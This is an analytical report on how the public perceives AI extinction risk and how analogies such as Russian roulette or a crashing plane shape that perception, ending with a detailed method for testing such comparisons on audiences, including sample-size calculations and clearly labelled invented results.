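Pollsters often ask Americans whether they fear AI but seldom ask whether they think anyone can change its course. The closest questions, from 2025 and 2026, are about control and trust.

| Opinion | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They have little or no control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | Pew, June 2025 |
| They want more control over it | 61% | Pew, June 2025 |
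| The development of AI needs to slow down | 66% | Ipsos, March 2026 |
| People need to keep up with the advance of AI | 76% | Ipsos, March 2026 |
| They have little or no confidence that the US government can regulate AI effectively | 67% | Pew, 2026 |
| They have little or no confidence that US companies will develop it responsibly | 59% | Pew, 2026 |

The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's later figures, and the campaign group Public Citizen collected those from Ipsos. The two Ipsos figures, 66% and 76%, add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Americans think both that AI must slow down and that people must keep up with it. These views are compatible, but people who hold both seem to be preparing for a future they didn't choose. Similarly, a survey by the Future of Life Institute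 (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that most Americans expected somebody to build superhuman AI, though some thought that governments or technical limits would prevent it.

Together with the strong support for independent safety standards, these answers suggest that many Americans like the remedy but doubt that it will work (low response efficacy). This isn't quite fatalism, because a person can distrust the current government and still think that another one could regulate AI well. In a March 2025 Pew survey cited by The Next Web, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Some of the doubt is probably about who is in power, and could ease after an election.

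There is less evidence on distress. In September 2026 Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) found that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI, but Thriveworks sells therapy and has a commercial interest in the subject. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), an article in *The Week*, quotes a therapist in Silicon Valley who discusses fears about AI every working day and has "never seen an existential threat like this". Some of this anxiety is about jobs. Months before the warnings, 47% of the adults YouGov (2026) surveyed already said they were concerned about advances in AI. Nobody can say how much distress the warnings added without a survey that asked the same question before and after September.

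### What a comparison implies about control

Every comparison in circulation can make the outcome seem open or settled, depending on which part of it a listener thinks about.

| Comparison | Reading that leaves something to do | Reading that suggests fate |
|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette | Whoever holds the gun can decline to pull the trigger | Someone else is holding the gun |
| Flight | Passengers can stay at the gate | Humanity is already on board |
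| Lottery | Nobody has to buy a ticket | Everyone already has a ticket, and the draw is pure chance |
| Die | Somebody has to decide to roll it | Nobody can affect how it lands |
| Lightning | People can go indoors | Storms come whatever people do |

Russian roulette leaves the most obvious room for a decision, because the danger doesn't exist until someone pulls the trigger. But in Russell's version the companies are playing and the listener can only protest, so a speaker who wants to avoid fatalism has to add who could stop them. The plane comparison has a similar gap, because listeners can refuse to board a plane but can't opt out of living on Earth. The speaker therefore needs to mention the regulator. The lottery is the worst of the five, because no one can influence the draw.

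These are interpretations of the comparisons, not findings. Nobody seems to have asked people who heard AI compared to a gamble whether they thought anyone could change the outcome. The closest test is Raimi and colleagues' study of a disease analogy for climate change, and almost all of the analogy's effects on belief disappeared when they repeated the study. Saying plainly what people can do is probably more reliable than implying it through a comparison.

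The analogy of a hundred imaginary worlds makes it easy to discuss how people's actions affect the outcome. If humanity dies out in ten of them, a speaker can ask what people did differently in the other ninety.

### Does 99% leave less to do than 10%?

An estimate of the risk, whether 99% or 10%, doesn't by itself show whether someone has given up. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of catastrophe if people make no serious effort to prevent it, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance if they do. A fatalist thinks the room for action, *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>, is zero. Someone who believes that both are 10%, perhaps because they think the technology is either safe or not and nothing can alter that, is a fatalist with a fairly low estimate. MIRI's "upward of 90%" is a *p*<sub>0</sub>, and MIRI thinks *p*<sub>1</sub> is much lower.

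Most speakers give one overall forecast, which also depends on the chance *a* that people will make the effort:

*P* = *a* × *p*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Two speakers can both forecast a 99% chance of catastrophe when only one of them is a fatalist. The fatalist thinks the chance is 99% whether or not people make an effort to prevent it (*p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are both 99%). The other speaker thinks catastrophe is certain without an effort and has a 10% chance with one, so a 99% forecast implies that the chance of an effort, *a*, is about 1%. This speaker thinks an effort would probably work but almost certainly won't be made.

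A forecast of 10% can also encourage complacency. If the risk is 50% without an effort to prevent the catastrophe (*p*<sub>0</sub>) and 5% with one (*p*<sub>1</sub>), an overall forecast of 10% implies that the speaker thinks there is about an 89% chance that people will make the effort. Listeners who hear 10% and leave the effort to others undermine the assumption that made the forecast low.

No experiment appears to have compared how listeners respond to a 10% and a 99% chance of AI catastrophe. Witte's theory would predict more resignation at 99%, because even a good remedy sounds hopeless when catastrophe is nearly certain. A speaker with a very high estimate therefore has more need to say what conditions the estimate assumes.

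### Whether alarm paralyses people or moves them

People who think doom messages paralyse people can cite the lost trees, the fall in efficacy after *The Day After*, and Americans' doubts that government can control AI. People who think alarm works can cite the positive average effect of fear appeals, the rise in intentions after the film, and the protests of the 1980s. They can also cite a SmarterArticles report that on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for deliberately slower progress in AI capabilities, and that the heads of rival developers Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk each endorsed the idea.

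The timing doesn't prove that the warnings caused the essay, and endorsing a slower pace is easier than slowing down. Campaigners also can't credit Coxon with the bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September, five days before the post. Still, SmarterArticles ignores these reactions when it concludes that "nothing happened" after the warnings, even though the same article describes them.

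Judging by the evidence, I think alarming messages don't usually paralyze people. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for backfire across many kinds of message and didn't find it, and the best evidence for paralysis, the tree planting, can plausibly be explained by tired participants. But alarm on its own seems to produce mostly low-effort reactions, such as sharing a post or telling a pollster that they intend to act. It may work best on people who already have the power to do something, as Reagan and the company heads did.

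For everyone else, the most promising addition is a reason to think that acting will help. A speaker might say:

"I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years if things go on as they are. Governments could lower that risk by refusing to allow systems that nobody has shown to be safe. They're more likely to do it if voters ask, and a letter to your representative is a reasonable start."

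If a million letters cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each would save about eight lives on average, by Gowers's arithmetic. This is one reply to listeners who object that a single letter changes nothing. The figure of a million is invented, and the true number could be far larger, but a small effect on a disaster of this size still justifies spending an evening on a letter.

A speaker who says that government policy can help has to believe it and should offer some evidence. Someone who thinks no policy would help should leave the claim out, even if fewer listeners then act.

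## Testing a comparison on its audience

A speaker can find out how people understand a comparison by trying it on some of them first. Health researchers have long done this with probabilities. The review Making Numbers Meaningful collected 1,119 findings from 316 papers, and *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) used them to check the standard advice for people who write decision guides for patients. Some of the advice had strong support, such as avoiding the 1-in-X format, but the evidence was weaker for advice about putting a number in context, which is what a comparison does.

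In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), two of the reviewers, conclude that no format for presenting probabilities is best for every purpose. For example, people change their intentions more when told that something doubles their risk than when given the probabilities before and after, but they calculate more accurately with the two probabilities. A tester therefore has to decide what a comparison is for before choosing how to measure its success.

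### Four versions of the same estimate

A study of the running example could vary only the text that follows a shared opening: "Imagine that an AI researcher tells you: 'My best guess is that there's a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years.' Other experts put the chance far lower."

| Version | What follows the opening |
|---|---|
| Plain percentage | "The researcher said this in an interview." |
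| Scale | A ladder from 90% (failing to guess one random digit) down to one in a million (roughly the chance of being killed by lightning within ten years), with the estimate marked |
| Roulette | "That is like pulling the trigger once on a revolver with a hundred chambers, ten of them loaded." |
| Plane | "That is like boarding a plane that has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board." |

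The versions share an opening because a plane version that left out "within ten years" might do worse for that reason alone. The plain version includes a dull sentence so that its readers also have something extra to read. The imaginary revolver has a hundred chambers so that the tester can also describe a 1% or a 50% chance by changing only the number of bullets.

### Questions that measure understanding

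Participants should answer after the message has left the screen, in this order:

| What it measures | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | What chance did the researcher give, as a percentage? | 10% |
| Event | What was it the chance of? (in your own words) | AI causing human extinction |
| Period | Over what period? | Ten years |
| Firmness | Is the figure a calculation from past cases, a figure most experts agree on, or one person's disputed guess? | One person's disputed guess |
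| Conversion | If the researcher is right, in how many of 1,000 worlds like ours would humanity die out within ten years? | 100 |
| Own estimate | What chance would you give? | None |
| Concern | How concerned are you about this, from 1 to 7? | None |
| Policy | Should governments let AI development carry on, require safety tests, slow it down, or halt it until it is safe? | None |

The conversion question comes after the questions about event and period because it gives away the answers to both. It is also a better test than the first question, which anyone who has glanced at the message can answer by repeating "10%". A separate question asks for people's own estimates because they may disagree with the researcher.

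It matters whether people can still see the message when they answer. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, call copying a number from the screen "identification" and remembering it "recall". They had to combine the two in their review because some papers didn't make clear which one the researchers had measured. To prevent this, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Report Research on the Communication of Health-Related Numbers*, ask researchers to state whether the message was still visible, print it word for word, give the exact wording of every question and define broad terms such as "comprehension".

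All groups must also answer in the same format. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 54% of users of Scottish avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered with a frequency, but only 18% did when they answered with a percentage. If the roulette group gave a number of bullets and the plane group gave a percentage, any difference between their answers could come from the format as well as the message.

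Asking people whether they understood a comparison is a poor test of whether they did. A study of cancer-prevention advice, *Optimising the European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, measured comprehension by asking people to rate how easy the message was to understand from 1 to 10, but someone who confidently misread the message would also give it a high score.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, found that readers can give higher ratings to a summary that they understand less well. Their participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In the American trial, 37% of those who read a plain-language statement of the uncertainty understood how unsure the benefit was, compared with 21% of those whose summary had no such statement. But readers rated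 the summary with the statement as somewhat less helpful.

The policy question measures what people say they want rather than what they do, but this may be good enough for choosing between versions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which compares results within 317 studies, reports that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Relative effectiveness doesn't predict how many people will act on a message, for example by writing a letter.

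### "Did this make you more concerned?"

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. One text described experts' concerns, and another was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. Participants read for three minutes on average. Afterward, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that changing how people see these risks is highly tractable.

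The pilot can't support that conclusion, mainly because of the question it asked. Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people asked how their opinion changed often report their current opinion instead. In a 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

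Graham and Coppock tested this with Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. When they asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to vote for him, and most Republicans said it made no difference. They also ran an experiment in which only some people read about the accusation, and everyone rated their support for him on a seven-point scale. The results were nearly the opposite. The accusation cut Republicans' support by two points and made almost no difference to Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw.

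People who were already worried about AI could have ticked "more concerned" in Wilson's pilot just to say that they were concerned. When AI Impacts asked people for the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after reading an argument, only 20% raised their estimate. Concern and probability are different things, but 20% is far below the 79% who ticked "more concerned" in Wilson's pilot.

The pilot also had no group that read nothing about AI, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging. Wilson cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. But this statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much responses differed across the four texts, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Wilson names the small sample as the main limitation, but a larger sample wouldn't fix the question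 or add the missing group.

When a tester can't divide an audience into groups, for example after a public talk, Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present opinion, then what it would have been if they hadn't heard the information. After a new COVID variant emerged, SurveyMonkey compared this two-step method with asking people directly whether their concern had changed. When asked directly, 39% said they had become more concerned, but only 17% had by the two-step method. People still guess badly what their opinion would have been. In the Cornish case, Democrats overstated the effect of the accusation by half a point and Republicans understated it by nearly a full point.

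### The sensitivity test

A comparison should make people react differently to different probabilities. Weinstein and Sandman (1993) made this one of seven standards for judging a risk message in *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, which they illustrated with warnings about radon gas in homes. They call it dose-response consistency, meaning that people who face a higher dose of a hazard should see the risk as greater, or be more ready to act, than people who face a lower one.

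For AI, the tester writes each of the four versions three times, once each for a 1%, 10% and 50% chance. In the roulette version the revolver has one, ten or fifty bullets, and in the ladder version only the mark moves. This makes twelve messages, and each participant reads one. Someone who read two would notice the change in number and might adjust their answers to match, which would hide the insensitivity to the number that the test is meant to detect.

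The tester then compares the answers of the 1% and 50% groups. Both concern and the share of people who want a halt should rise with the probability. Nobody can say how much concern a 10% chance of extinction deserves, so the tester uses the plain percentage version as the baseline. If concern rises by two points between 1% and 50% in the plain version but by only half a point in the roulette version, the roulette comparison has made people less sensitive to the odds.

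### Assigning people and counting them

A computer should assign participants to versions at random. Otherwise, worried people might choose the roulette version, or the plane version might go out on a day when AI is in the news. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance before they read anything. A control group reads a text of similar length about something else. Comparing it with the other groups shows whether reading the estimate in any form changes people's concern or policy choices.

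Chance differences shrink as groups grow. To compare the average answers of two groups, a tester needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>

people in each, where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With *d* = 0.2, *n* is about 390. A difference that small means that a random person from one group gives a higher answer than a random person from the other about 56% of the time. Groups of this size can also detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who answer a question correctly. Wilson had 25 readers per text, enough to detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations.

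Some questions need far more people, because they compare one difference with another.

| Question, for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|
| Do people who read the plane version worry more than those who read the plain one? | 390 per group |
| Does concern rise less between 1% and 50% in the roulette version than in the plain one? | 785 per group |
| Does a comparison help numerate people more than less numerate ones? | 1,570 per version |

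Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people from an online panel, or about $1.57 each. At that price, four groups of 390 would cost about $2,450, and the sensitivity test, with twelve groups of 785, would cost about $14,800. A longer questionnaire would cost more. At the $4.30 Holst and colleagues paid each American participant, the sensitivity test would cost about $40,500.

Testers should also recruit more people than they plan to analyse. Holst and colleagues assigned 730 Americans to versions but analysed only 543, after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or wore glasses. At that rate, a tester needs to recruit about 525 people to end up with 390. It is safer to check attention before people see the message, because if a frightening version made more people click through carelessly, removing them afterwards would leave groups that were no longer comparable.

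Preregistration means publishing the study plan, including the versions, questions, main outcome and rules for excluding people, before collecting any answers. It matters here because four versions form six pairs, and comparing each pair on five measures takes thirty tests. If no version had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 79% of the time. Holst and colleagues registered their trial, named four main outcomes in advance and labelled the analyses they added later.

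They also showed drafts to a handful of people first and revised the drafts several times. A few such interviews about AI comparisons could reveal misreadings the tester hadn't thought of, such as that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

### Numeracy and memory

Holst and colleagues measured numeracy with three questions, and about half of their participants got at least one wrong. The researchers found no credible evidence that numeracy changed the effect of the wording, but with 70 to 100 people per version in each country, they could have detected only a very large difference. A tester who can't recruit 1,570 people per version should still report the results for less numerate people separately, but treat them as tentative.

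Most people who hear a comparison will have to remember it, so the tester should ask the same questions again after about two weeks. In one experiment in Ancker and colleagues' review, participants remembered a measure called heart age better than percentages after two weeks. Heart age tells people at high risk of heart disease that their heart is older than they are. A revolver may be just as easy to remember, but a person can recall that someone compared AI to Russian roulette and forget the ten bullets, so the follow-up should ask for the number again. Many participants won't come back, and if a third drop out, the tester has to start with about 585 per group.

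### Three invented results

The figures in this table are invented, and each row represents a separate imaginary trial of the 10% message. "Understood" means the person gave the right number, event and period.

| Invented trial | Concern (1 to 7), plain | Concern, comparison | Understood, plain | Understood, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | 4.2 | 4.9 | 64% | 48% |
| Plane | 4.2 | 4.7 | 64% | 75% |

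In the invented roulette trial, concern rises and understanding falls. Someone who wants to inform should drop the comparison. A campaigner might be tempted to keep it, but it would raise concern partly by confusing people. The wrong answers are worth reading before deciding, because Weinstein and Sandman's standards also include whether a message's failures are of the more acceptable kind. If most of those who got it wrong wrote 17%, they were probably thinking of an ordinary six-chamber revolver, and a clearer sentence might fix that. If they wrote that a tenth of humanity will die, the comparison has misled them about what the estimate describes.

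In the invented plane trial, both rise, which is the result a speaker hopes for. People most likely learned from the plane how large 10% is. They might also have been reacting to the thought of a plane crash, so the tester should look at the 1% version. If the plane raises concern just as much at 1%, part of the effect probably comes from the plane itself. The trial also doesn't test what happens once listeners hear a reply. In the asbestos trial, an expert's criticism cancelled the effect of a list of risks, so another group could read the comparison followed by a sceptic's answer.

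In a third invented trial, people who read the roulette version rate their concern at 5.9 whether the chance is 1% or 50%, while concern in the plain version rises from 3.4 to 5.3. This looks like probability neglect, but the tester has to check the other answers to confirm it. If people in the 50% group can't convert that figure to 500 worlds in 1,000, they may not have understood it. If they can, but their own estimates of the chance match the 1% group's, they may not believe the researcher. Readers may also reasonably think that even a 1% chance of extinction is intolerable. The policy question can help identify this view, because people who hold it should want strict measures at 1% as well as at 50%. If concern had been flat in the plain version too, the tester would have no reason to attribute the unchanged ratings to the roulette analogy.
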